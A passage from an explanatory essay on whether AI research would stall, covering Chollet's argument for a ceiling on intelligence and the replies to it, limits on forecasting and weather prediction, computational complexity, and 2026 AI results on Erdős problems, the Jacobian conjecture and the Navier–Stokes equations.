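We could infer little about physics or medicine from even a good estimate of r for AI research. AI research is almost entirely digital and has many clear measures of success, so an AI can try a change and quickly see whether it helped. Cunningham and colleagues consider the possibility that AI could become rapidly better at this kind of work without improving much at tasks whose results are harder to check.

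Most other fields also lack this feedback. A new theory of gravity, for example, does not produce more physicists. If AI research supplied physics with a thousand times as many researchers and their number then stayed the same, growth in physics would jump and then decline, as in the earlier example.

The value of r also varies widely between fields. Bloom and colleagues' figures imply an r of about 5 for computer chips, since the number of transistors grew by roughly 35% a year and the number of researchers by only about 7%. Chips did become harder to improve, but each doubling of research effort still produced roughly five doublings in the number of transistors. The 18-fold rise in researchers is therefore not evidence that the progress of self-improving AI would slow. If the researchers had been programs whose numbers grew in proportion to the number of transistors, progress would have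 accelerated, at least until some other limit intervened.

The same study implies an r of only about 0.3 for the whole American economy. In a field with that r, a thousandfold increase in effort would raise knowledge about eightfold before growth returned to its old rate. Part of the gap comes from the units, because a chip with twice as many transistors does not make its users twice as productive. Doubling knowledge in physics is even harder to define, and nobody has a reliable r for the problem Einstein worked on for his last thirty years.

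## Whether intelligence itself has a ceiling

The AI researcher François Chollet thinks that intelligence has an upper limit and that the cleverest people are close to it. If he is right, a superintelligence could think faster than human scientists and far outnumber them by running many copies of itself, but its individual ideas would not be much better than theirs. It would have to rely on speed and numbers alone to get past the problems on which they stall.

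### Chollet's case in 2017

In his 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, Chollet argues that no one can make a mind more and more intelligent by improving the mind alone. In his view, intelligence also depends on a body, an environment and a culture, so a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. If a better brain were enough, he argues, people with exceptional IQs would already have solved the great open problems. He thinks most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in things like books and computers.

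Chollet's main evidence is the history of science. Science improves itself in that discoveries provide tools for further discoveries, but he sees only linear progress. He writes that physicists achieved about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, although far more people and money went into the later period. In AI Podcast's *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he accepts that people can speed up any kind of problem-solving but expects some other part of the system to become the bottleneck.

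The computer scientist Boaz Barak replied in *On the impossiblity of intelligence explosion* (2017) that science has been accelerating. The disagreement is hard to settle because nobody has a unit for comparing quantum mechanics with the Standard Model. Even if scientific progress had been linear, that would not show that intelligence has a ceiling, since the remaining discoveries may be harder.

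### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answers the essay point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He objects mainly to inferring the limits of all minds from the limits of humans. He argues that all human brains have nearly the same design, so the gap between an average person and Einstein is little evidence of what a different design could do. Similarly, the abilities of the cleverest chimpanzee would be a poor basis for concluding that humans can't reach the Moon.

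Yudkowsky's main example is the game of Go. No person could have worked out its strategy alone and then beaten the world's best players, but DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero did so in three days by playing against itself. Yudkowsky also doubts that a crowd is always cleverer than its best member. The chess champion Garry Kasparov once won a game against thousands of people who coordinated their moves online with the help of four strong players.

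Chollet had also cited the no-free-lunch theorem, according to which no method beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replies that the real world contains only some of these problems, and most of them have patterns. He illustrates this with Laplace's rule for predicting a coin that may be biased:

chance of heads = (heads so far + 1) ÷ (tosses so far + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule gives about a 67% chance of heads. A rule that always predicts 73% does slightly better if the coin's true chance of heads is 73%, but much worse with most other coins, so Laplace's rule is more general. A person is more general still. After seeing heads, tails, tails repeated many times, a person will predict the next toss almost perfectly, while Laplace's rule approaches a one-third chance of heads. None of these methods would help in a world of pure noise,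 but nobody would do science in such a world.

Yudkowsky broadly agrees that recent scientific progress has been linear, though he blames bureaucracy. He also concedes that physicists may be running out of physics to discover.

### Intelligence as a conversion ratio

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns experience into new skills. This efficiency cannot rise forever, because any experience contains a limited amount of information. In March 2026, Chollet compared raising intelligence to "making the ball rounder" instead of building a taller tower. Once a ball is nearly round, more polishing hardly changes it. He thinks smart people are near the limit, though not quite at it. Machines will have other advantages, such as faster processing and perfect memory, but he thinks people can get most of these from external tools.

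A limit of this kind exists in theory. An ideal method called Solomonoff induction predicts data using every computer program that could have produced it, and halves a program's weight for each extra binary digit in its length. If the true rule is a program 1,000 digits long, the method will wrongly predict the next digit of the data at most about 1,000 times, because each mistake rules out programs holding at least half of the remaining weight. No computer can run this method exactly, and nobody has measured how far people fall short of it.

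A limit on the ratio also doesn't limit ability, because a system can make up for a low ratio with more experience. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its three days of training, while a professional who played ten games a day for fifty years would play about 180,000. By Chollet's measure, the program was much less intelligent than the professional, but it would win every game. The ratio matters more in fields such as drug research, where nobody can run millions of clinical trials because experience is slow or expensive to get.

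In his blog reply *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Alex Towell accepts that people learn very efficiently from a few examples, but he thinks they are near the limit only for the kinds of problem their brains evolved to solve. People can consider only about seven things at once, which works well when a problem divides into small parts. Someone can record 500 variables in a notebook but still has to think about them a few at a time.

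Suppose a cell dies whenever an odd number of 20 genes are active, and each gene is active at random half the time. Studying any 19 of the genes reveals nothing about whether the cell will die. Once somebody proposes the rule, a biologist with a notebook can easily check it by counting. But a biologist who compares a few genes at a time would struggle to notice it. So external tools like the notebook help more with testing such a pattern than with finding it.

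Towell's real example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which depend on interactions among hundreds or thousands of building blocks. Chollet could answer that people built AlphaFold and use it as a tool. But if every AI counts as a human tool, people with tools could never fall behind AI, whatever it achieved.

One of Towell's concessions to Chollet is out of date. He writes that people score about 85% on ARC, Chollet's test of finding a hidden rule from a few examples, and that AI systems score much lower. The ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) reports that the Anthropic model scored 97.5% on the original version of the test. But the model had learned from far more text than any person could read, so its score doesn't show that it turns experience into skill more efficiently than people do.

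### Whether there is a single quantity to extend

A ceiling on intelligence makes sense only if intelligence is one quantity, and Steven Pinker denies that it is. In his second exchange with Aaronson, he accepts that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so psychologists can calculate a general factor. But he compares this factor to a magazine's overall rating for cars. A car with a better engine often has better suspension too, but nobody could learn how engines work from the rating or design a "supercar" by extrapolating it. Pinker adds that if superintelligence meant very high scores on parts of IQ tests, simple programs had it in the 1970s.

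In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reach a similar view from philosophy. They describe general intelligence as the ability to achieve many goals in many environments. Any choice of how much each goal and environment should count would be arbitrary, so there is no single ranking of intelligence. They expect AI to combine superhuman insight with errors that few people would make.

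If intelligence is a bundle of abilities, each ability may have its own ceiling, and people may be close to some ceilings and far from others. This view is as much of a problem for Chollet as for people who imagine an AI with an IQ of 10,000. A contributor to the discussion *Contra Alexander on the Bitter Lesson and IQ* thinks the case for an intelligence explosion is only slightly weaker if intelligence is a bundle. An AI doesn't need a general factor to exceed people at everything research requires.

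Aaronson replied to Pinker that the size of the human brain was limited by the width of the birth canal, the need to move around, and the brain's demand for energy. There was also no selection pressure for skill at algebraic number theory. Aaronson therefore sees no reason to think that the brain is anywhere near the limit of what is physically possible. This is a good argument that better minds could exist, but it doesn't show how much more they would discover, since a brain ten times larger might be only slightly better at physics.

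### Errors that no forecaster can remove

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the limit on performance comes from the task rather than from the intelligence applied to it. They think there are relatively few real-world tasks at which AI can far surpass people, as it does at chess. At many others, they argue, people are already close to the irreducible error, the part of a prediction's error that no reasoner can remove because the available data do not contain the answer. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly in teams, at forecasting events such as elections.

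The Brier score shows how such a limit works. It is the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If an event has a true probability p, the expected score is:

p × (1 − p) + (forecast − p)²

If an event has a 70% chance of happening, the best possible forecast is 70%, which has an average squared error of 0.21. A forecast of 60% has an average squared error of 0.22, so a superintelligence could improve on it by only 0.01. But the probability depends on what the forecaster can know. Most people can only give a coin toss a 50% chance of landing heads, but a forecaster with a camera that measured the coin's spin could make a much better prediction.

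By 2026, AI had come close to the best human forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* compares superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record, with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 from early 2025. The superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 and the model 0.101 (lower is better). If the superforecasters had given the true probabilities, that gap would mean the model's forecasts were typically off by about 14 percentage points.

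The forecasting site Metaculus tested newer systems on events between January and May 2026. Its *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that 173 bots forecast on 297 questions, and that ten professionals who answered 99 of the same questions still did better than the bots. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, from the middle of the year, gives the best AI systems a score of about 31 and the best people 36, where higher is better, and predicts parity in about six months. Some leading human forecasters told its author that they were no longer sure they could win.

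These results fit Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, since AI has approached the top human level without clearly passing it. They would also fit steady improvement that is about to pass that level. The evidence for the prediction would be much stronger if several generations of AI reached the level of the best people and then stopped improving. Even this would not prove it, because the systems might share a weakness or lack some data.

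A small gain in accuracy can also matter a great deal in research. Suppose 1% of projects lead to a hit, and one scientist can't tell which are more promising, so gives each a 1% chance. Another can identify a tenth of the projects as having a 5% chance each, which leaves the rest with about 0.6%. The second scientist's Brier score is less than 2% better, but working only on the promising projects yields five times as many hits per project. So even if human forecasters were close to the irreducible error, an AI that forecast slightly more accurately could have far shorter dry spells.

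### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

The best-known limit on prediction is in weather forecasting. Meteorologists have long held that nobody can predict the details of the weather more than about two weeks ahead, because small errors in describing today's weather grow into large ones.

In the simplest chaotic systems, errors double at a constant rate. If they double every day, extending a useful forecast by ten days requires measurements about 1,000 times as accurate, but better measurements can always extend it further. In 1969, Edward Lorenz described a worse possibility, in which errors grow faster at smaller scales and then spread to larger ones. Suppose the first improvement in measurement adds a week to forecasts, the next adds half a week, and each further one adds half as much as the one before it. The total gain would never exceed two weeks, however good the measurements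 or the forecaster.

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenged this limit with GraphCast, Google DeepMind's AI weather model. They ran the model from the recorded weather at a starting time and compared its forecast with what happened. They repeated this many times, slightly changing the starting conditions each time to reduce the error. The changes were about as large as the usual uncertainty in weather records.

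For 732 starting times in 2020, this reduced the forecast error ten days ahead by 86% on average, and no case failed. A smaller set of 61 forecasts, run with more precise arithmetic, stayed practically useful for 27.5 days and kept a weaker statistical relationship with the real weather for 33 days.

But Vonich and Hakim chose the starting conditions after they knew the outcome. They show that good starting conditions exist for GraphCast, but leave open whether anybody could find them in advance. Some of the changes also seem to have corrected faults in GraphCast rather than errors in the weather records. The same starting conditions reduced the error after four days by 62% in GraphCast but by only 21% in Pangu-Weather, another AI model.

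GraphCast may also be the wrong kind of model for this question, because it lacks the rapid growth of small errors that Lorenz described. Vonich and Hakim suggest that this growth may have little effect on large weather systems. Another explanation, proposed in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026), is that the models' training data leave out small, fast movements of air.

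Researchers trained AI models on a simplified atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Models trained only on widely spaced snapshots of the slow variables forecast them well but lacked the butterfly effect, the rapid growth of small errors. Models trained on the full data reproduced this growth, but their forecasts were about seven times worse. A forecaster can therefore do better by ignoring details and learning their average effect. The absence of the butterfly effect in a model is also poor evidence that the real atmosphere lacks it. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) found that four more recent AI models also did poorly at reproducing the fast early growth of very small errors.

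The two-week limit may thus still be correct, but an earlier estimate in weather forecasting is a reason to be cautious about such claims. Hassanzadeh and colleagues mention an estimate that forecasting from past data alone would require about 10³⁰ years of records. AI models now do it with about 40 years. The estimate assumed that a forecaster would search for a past day almost identical to today, so it applied only to that method.

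### Problems that no computer can solve in general

Some limits apply to every reasoner that works like a computer. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop, so even a superintelligence could not write one that does. But the theorem only rules out a single method that works for all cases. Anyone can see that a program which prints one word and ends will stop, and a cleverer reasoner may settle many cases that people cannot.

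Other problems are solvable but seem to require enormous work. A salesman who wants the shortest round trip through 20 cities has about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible routes. A computer that checks a billion routes per second needs almost two years to try them all. A computer 1,000 times as fast could handle only 22 cities in the same time. This problem is NP-hard, which means a fast method for solving every case would also provide fast methods for thousands of other difficult problems. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

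In practice, people solve much larger cases. In 2006, mathematicians found the shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip, using methods that rule out huge numbers of routes at once. For a map of 1.9 million towns, programs have found a route at most about 0.05% longer than the shortest possible. The theory is about finding exact answers in the worst cases, but a salesman has an ordinary case and would accept a nearly perfect answer.

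The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that proofs of a problem's computational difficulty are weak evidence of how far AI could surpass people. The limits they establish apply to human brains too, so they cannot by themselves keep a machine at the human level. A machine can look for an approximation or a special case, or replace the problem with an easier one that serves the same purpose. Predicting how a protein folds is NP-hard even in a very simplified model, but AlphaFold makes useful predictions because it needs to handle only the proteins that occur in nature, or ones like them.

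Some problems have no such workaround. A good secret code is designed so that nearly every case is hard and an approximately correct key is useless. Trying every possible key of 128 binary digits would take about ten trillion years at a billion billion keys per second. A superintelligence would have to find a flaw in the code or steal the key. Some open problems in science are probably more like route planning, and others more like codes.

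### Small gains near the top

Some contributors to the forum LessWrong take nearly the opposite view to Chollet's, arguing that small gains in intelligence near the top of the human range bring very large gains in discovery. Einstein's brain had about the same size and design as other people's, yet he made several major discoveries in 1905 while working at a patent office. If intelligence follows a bell curve, the most intelligent of eight billion people should be only about two IQ points ahead of the next. So a small advantage seems to have had a huge effect, and an AI slightly more intelligent than Einstein might discover far more than he did.

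One objection is that Einstein came at the right time. Many more people do physics today, and some are presumably as able as he was, but none has had a year like his 1905. This suggests that physicists have already made most of the discoveries within reach of such a mind. A defender of the argument could reply that Einstein was rare in more than intelligence, since few physicists combine the confidence to pursue an unfashionable idea with the willingness to drop it when it fails.

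Another objection is that credit in science goes to whoever finishes first. Suppose one physicist solves every problem in ten months and a rival takes eleven. The first physicist makes all the discoveries, but the rival would have made each one only a month later. This may partly explain Einstein's reputation for special relativity, since Lorentz and Poincaré were close to it. It explains less of his reputation for general relativity, where he was further ahead.

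Einstein may also have been born with easy improvements that evolution had left unmade. Abstract physics was useless to hunter-gatherers, so evolution did not select for skill at it, and a small change to an ordinary brain might have made it much better at physics. AI developers already train their systems for abstract reasoning and have probably made many of the equivalent changes. If so, AI would not suddenly leap ahead when it reached Einstein's level, though it might still improve steadily past it.

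The career studies give some evidence that small gains matter. In the model by Sinatra and colleagues, doubling a physicist's personal factor Q multiplied the expected number of hits by almost eight. At that rate, a 10% increase in Q would produce about a third more hits. So even if Chollet is right that the best minds have little room to improve, a small improvement could noticeably shorten dry spells. But Q measures citations per paper, and nobody knows how it depends on intelligence.

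### Regularities too complex to state

Noah Smith takes Chollet's ceiling seriously, and had suggested a year earlier that people may be close to the best possible at extracting patterns from a few examples. But he thinks machines could make discoveries that people cannot, because machines can hold huge amounts of data in memory and find patterns spread across all of it.

Smith calls such patterns "cloud laws". They are regular enough to use but too complicated for a person to grasp or explain. His example is language. Linguists spent decades looking for simple rules that would let a computer converse like a person, and language models now converse that way, though nobody can write down the rules. Smith suggests that economies, turbulent air and the hot gases in fusion reactors might have similar regularities.

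A human research team cannot easily make up for this, because its members must put what they know into words to share it. Smith describes how the German company Zeiss makes extremely smooth mirrors using many small tricks spread among its employees, none of whom knows them all. He thinks an AI that received data from sensors throughout a factory could learn such tricks and test improvements much faster than people do.

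AI weather models may already be an example of Smith's idea. Physicists have to write explicit formulas for the effect of small clouds and gusts on larger weather systems, and these formulas are a major source of error in their forecasts. AI models learn the average effect from data, without a formula. Hassanzadeh and colleagues consider this a major reason for the AI models' surprising accuracy.

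But the same models have trouble with extreme weather unlike anything in their training data. A pattern learned from examples may fail in cases unlike those examples, whereas a stated law can apply far beyond the observations that led to it. General relativity, for instance, implied the existence of black holes decades before astronomers found one.

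## What AI systems have achieved on open research problems

No existing AI system is a superintelligence, so the record of current systems can't settle whether one would stall. But in 2026 AI systems began to solve mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. These solutions help explain why people were stuck, and the systems' failures on other problems give some idea of where a machine gets stuck. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, where researchers don't have to wait for experiments and a computer can often check the result.

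### Sixty-eight Erdős problems

Thomas Bloom's website lists 1,217 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, of which 652 were still unsolved in August 2026. Some are central to whole fields, while others are so obscure that hardly anyone had tried them. AI systems solved many of the obscure ones with small changes to known methods.

Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) set a harder test in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Bloom chose 68 conjectures whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it. An AI system had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It had one attempt at each, with up to 72 hours and $300 of computing. It could not use the internet, but it had a library of 476,000 mathematics papers.

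A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. Four other models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, solved none. Further attempts with Astra, on larger budgets, raised its total to five:

| Conjecture | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: If all subsets of n whole numbers have different sums, the largest number is at least a fixed fraction of 2ⁿ | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
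| 74: A network can need infinitely many colours even if all its finite parts very nearly need only two | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126: The sums of pairs from n numbers have, between them, more different prime factors than any fixed multiple of log n | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548: A network with enough connections contains every tree of a given size | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
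| 571: For every fraction α from 1 to just under 2, there is a pattern that limits networks without it to about n^α connections | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Repeated attempts at the same conjecture help to show whether failures come from bad luck or difficulty. Epoch AI, the institute that runs the test, completed two to five attempts on each of 56 other conjectures, and all 172 attempts failed. If every attempt had the same chance of success, as in Simonton's equal-odds rule, that chance would be about 7%, and the odds of six successes in six attempts at one conjecture would be one in seven million. So the conjectures must differ greatly in how hard they are for Astra, which can solve a couple of them nearly every time and most of them hardly ever.

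Luck matters for the few conjectures in between. Someone who tried conjecture 548 only once would probably have concluded that Astra couldn't solve it. Some of the 56 may also be solvable with luck, but probably not many. If three of them each had a one-in-three chance of being solved per attempt, the probability that all three would remain unsolved after three attempts each is below 3%.

Running more copies of Astra on the same budget would therefore have achieved little. A newer model achieved much more. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 conjectures had been solved by 29 October, many of them by an unreleased OpenAI model. Astra did not solve twelve of those 17 and had failed at least once on each, so the apparent roadblock in September was, for those twelve, a limit of that model.

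The test may also understate AI's ability, because a model can find a correct argument but reach its spending limit while translating it into Lean. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved another of Erdős's conjectures, about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the written proof was 18 pages, but the later Lean version was 1.2 million lines. Most of those lines prove a known theorem that was not yet in Lean's library.

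### A counterexample anyone can check

The Jacobian conjecture had been open since 1939, and its two-dimensional version since 1884. It concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches space around each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first.

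In July 2026, during the World Cup final, the mathematician Levent Alpöge asked Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 about the conjecture. NDTV's *AI Cracks 87-Year-Old Math Mystery That Had Stumped Mathematicians Since 1939* (2026) gives the answer he posted, a map that turns the numbers x, y and z into these three:

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

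The determinant is −2 everywhere, so the map could be undone if the conjecture were true. But the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0), as anyone can check by substitution. The map therefore can't be undone, and the conjecture is false. Terence Tao and other mathematicians have confirmed the result. The two-dimensional version is still open.

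This is good evidence that people can stall without a roadblock. Nothing in the formula was beyond a mathematician of 1939, so nobody had to wait for a measurement or a new branch of mathematics. The formula resembles one of the apples in Price's model that nobody had happened to reach for. SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula* quotes somebody on a mathematics forum who remarked in 2017 that a smart undergraduate might write down a counterexample. It also says that two famous mathematicians, Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner, published proofs of the conjecture that turned out to be wrong. Anyone who believed the conjecture would have had less reason to search for a counterexample.

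The unit-distance result looks similar. For almost 80 years, mathematicians thought that arrangements like a square grid were about the best possible, and the model found better ones. OpenAI emphasises that the model was general-purpose, with no special training for mathematics, and that outside mathematicians checked the proof. Two of Astra's five Erdős results were also disproofs. Counterexamples may suit AI because a system can quickly try many unpromising ideas, but Astra's other three results were proofs, so this can't fully explain the systems' success.

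### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million reward. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced a proof that such a flow can break down.

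OpenAI used far more computing on the Navier-Stokes problem than Epoch AI did on the Erdős conjectures. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced roughly 130 billion tokens of text. One agent working nonstop would need about a hundred years to work as many hours. Work on the problem evidently could benefit from a large number of agents, though OpenAI has not published what 100 or 1,000 agents would have achieved.

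People were still making progress on this problem when OpenAI started. The mathematician Martin Hairer told NPR that everyone expected it to be the next Millennium problem to be solved (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). OpenAI began its effort after hearing rumours that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster had solved a related problem. The two men later alleged that OpenAI had gained access to their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies. The proof therefore shows how fast a large group of agents can finish research that people had nearly completed, but it is weaker evidence that agents can restart research that has stalled.

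Mathematicians who spoke to NPR believed the proof was correct but had learned very little from its 166 pages. In October, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, but by a different argument from the paper's. OpenAI says its models may have found two proofs. If Hansen is right, the result is probably true, but the Lean code does not verify the paper's argument.

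### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model. They cover 372 groups of related results, some of which solve a problem while others make partial progress. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* says that nearly all of them came from a single agent answering a single prompt. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive public service for hard questions.

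OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. One contained a sign error that invalidated its argument, and the other two depended on it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the company revised 14 more to correct proofs, statements or citations. The sign error shows that a mistake can spread through a machine's work, as it can through a human's, when later papers build on an earlier one.

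Only three of the 722 papers have been withdrawn, but experts have not read them all. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof by late November. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the rest to be correct or fixable, but also expects some errors, possibly serious ones. Readers may find the papers too hard to follow to spot these errors. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read a paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible.

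OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October. One is a proof in every dimension of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how small a set can be if it contains a line segment in every direction. Mathematicians had previously settled it only up to three dimensions. Another result would disprove the exponential time hypothesis, which concerns puzzles made up of many yes-or-no questions whose answers must together satisfy every condition. Since 1999, computer scientists had assumed that the time needed to solve the hardest of these puzzles grows exponentially with the number of questions. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI's model has produced a faster method, and that two of the people who developed the hypothesis are among those checking it. If they confirm the method, the supposed limit on every reasoner will turn out to have applied only to the methods people knew.

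The third claimed result is that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. Proving this is part of another Millennium problem, but OpenAI has not released its 1,147-page proof.

| Claim | Announced in 2026 | State of verification |
|---|---|---|
| The unit-distance conjecture is false | May | Outside mathematicians checked the proof, and a Lean version exists |
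| The Jacobian conjecture is false in three dimensions | July | Mathematicians have confirmed the formula |
| A fluid flow can break down | September | The Lean proof is probably sound but does not match the paper |
| The results in the 722 manuscripts | October | About 42% of the main results have Lean proofs; OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised others |
| The Kakeya conjecture holds in every dimension | October | The proof is public, and experts are studying it |
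| The exponential time hypothesis is false | October | The proof and a Lean version are public, and three specialists are coordinating the checks |
| Yang–Mills theory has a sound mathematical basis | October | A committee of five physicists has the proof |

### Failures that nobody announces

Suppose two companies each announce that their AI has solved ten famous problems. The announcements look the same, but one company tried 20 problems and the other tried 4,000, so the first system solved half of its problems and the second solved one in 400. Because a stall is a run of failures, we need to know about the failures more than the successes to judge whether AI stalls.

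Companies rarely publish their AI systems' failures on open problems. In a 2026 lecture quoted by Adamczewski and Bloom, Terence Tao complained that "successes are announced and failures are not". He added that outsiders seldom learn what the successes cost or how much human mathematicians helped. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes ten new results that Astra produced in August. One of the company's researchers acknowledged at the time that attempts at other major problems had failed, but OpenAI did not disclose how many, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*.

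The October release was somewhat more open. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. With 372 groups of results, the success rate would be about 9%, or lower if partial progress doesn't count. But OpenAI has not listed the problems the model failed to solve, as Sutherland has asked it to do. Without that list, outsiders can't tell whether the failures were concentrated among the deep problems or spread evenly.

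A success rate also depends on how the problems were chosen. Adamczewski and Bloom mention an earlier project in which an AI agent attempted all 353 statements of Erdős problems then available in Lean. It settled nine, or 2.5%, which is close to Astra's 3%. But Bloom had chosen his 68 for their difficulty, while the earlier set included many minor variants, so Astra's performance was much more impressive. In another project, mathematicians set ten problems that they had solved but not published. Seven of the ten received a passing answer from at least one of four AI systems. The mathematicians already knew that all ten had short proofs, whereas an open problem may not have one.

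Several mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model invented some of the questions it answered, because the questions were so specific or went against what experts believed. OpenAI did not respond when Scientific American asked about this. Posing good questions is an important research skill that the Erdős test does not measure. But a model that picks its own questions can also pick ones it can answer, and its success rate would then be weak evidence about whether it gets stuck.

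Once a result is public, other models can often reach it too. One of the ten results in August was that nonsofic groups, an unusual kind of group, exist. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi notes that two models already available to the public then proved the same thing when people asked them to. He concludes that the obstacle is often just asking the right question. That is plausible, but the people who asked already knew the answer and that a proof of it existed. A mathematician in 1950 who somehow knew that the Jacobian conjecture was false would have saved years of trying to prove it.

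Older announcements deserve extra suspicion. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had found solutions in published papers that Bloom did not know about. The Jacobian formula could not have been found this way, because nobody had published it. But many solutions to open problems combine known techniques, and experts may need a long time to decide how much in them is new.

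It is also becoming harder to say who solved a problem. For another of its collections, Epoch AI used to credit AI with a solution only if no human had helped. It changed this policy in September 2026, according to its *Open Problems*, after several cases in which people had directed an AI step by step. Whether a person and an AI working this way stall depends partly on the person, who can notice that an approach is hopeless and suggest another.

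### Whether longer runs keep paying

In 2024, AI agents seemed to make quick progress on research tasks and then stall, while human experts kept improving. METR's RE-Bench compared the two on seven tasks in AI research, such as making a program run faster. When each side had two hours, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the agents. With 32 hours in total, divided among several attempts, the experts scored about twice as high.

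The Erdős attempts show that this had changed by 2026, at least in mathematics. Astra's 14 successful attempts took between 5 and 84 hours, and nine of them took more than ten. An agent that levelled off after two hours would have solved nothing. Higher spending also brought in new conjectures:

| Cost per attempt | Successful attempts within this cost | Different conjectures solved |
|---|---|---|
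| Up to $100 | 2 | 1 |
| Up to $300 | 10 | 2 |
| Up to $500 | 12 | 4 |
| Up to $1,000 | 13 | 5 |
| Up to $1,400 | 14 | 5 |

This is not a proper curve of success against budget, because it counts only successes, and Epoch AI gave some attempts more money than others. The original run gives a slightly cleaner comparison. Epoch AI at first calculated Astra's costs using an older model's prices, so the failed attempts cost about $550 each instead of $300. In that run, Astra also disproved conjecture 1 for $405, a result Epoch AI left out of the official score. Nearly doubling the limit raised the number of solutions from two to three.

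Beyond that, the returns were poor. The official run cost about $20,000 and produced two solutions, while all the attempts together cost over $220,000 and produced five. On average, each doubling of spending raised the total number of solutions by about 30%. The true returns are probably better, since some of the extra money went on solving the same conjectures again. Adamczewski and Bloom call for a systematic study of how success grows with the length and number of attempts.

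Solving a conjecture again can produce a new argument. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom think that Astra's six disproofs of conjecture 74 contain three different arguments, and that its four proofs of conjecture 126 also contain three. Its two disproofs of conjecture 1 are essentially the same. This variety eases the earlier worry that copies of one model would all follow the same dead end. But these attempts all succeeded, and nobody has reported whether the 172 failures were equally varied.

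OpenAI's results suggest that a better model can reduce the need for long runs. In October, its unreleased model needed about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking for an average result, though it had needed 10,000 agents and several days for Navier–Stokes. A system might therefore stall on a problem until its developers give it far more computing power or build a successor that can solve it easily. In either case, outside effort ends the stall, much as a new generation of physicists solved problems that the previous one could not.

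### Research without a proof checker

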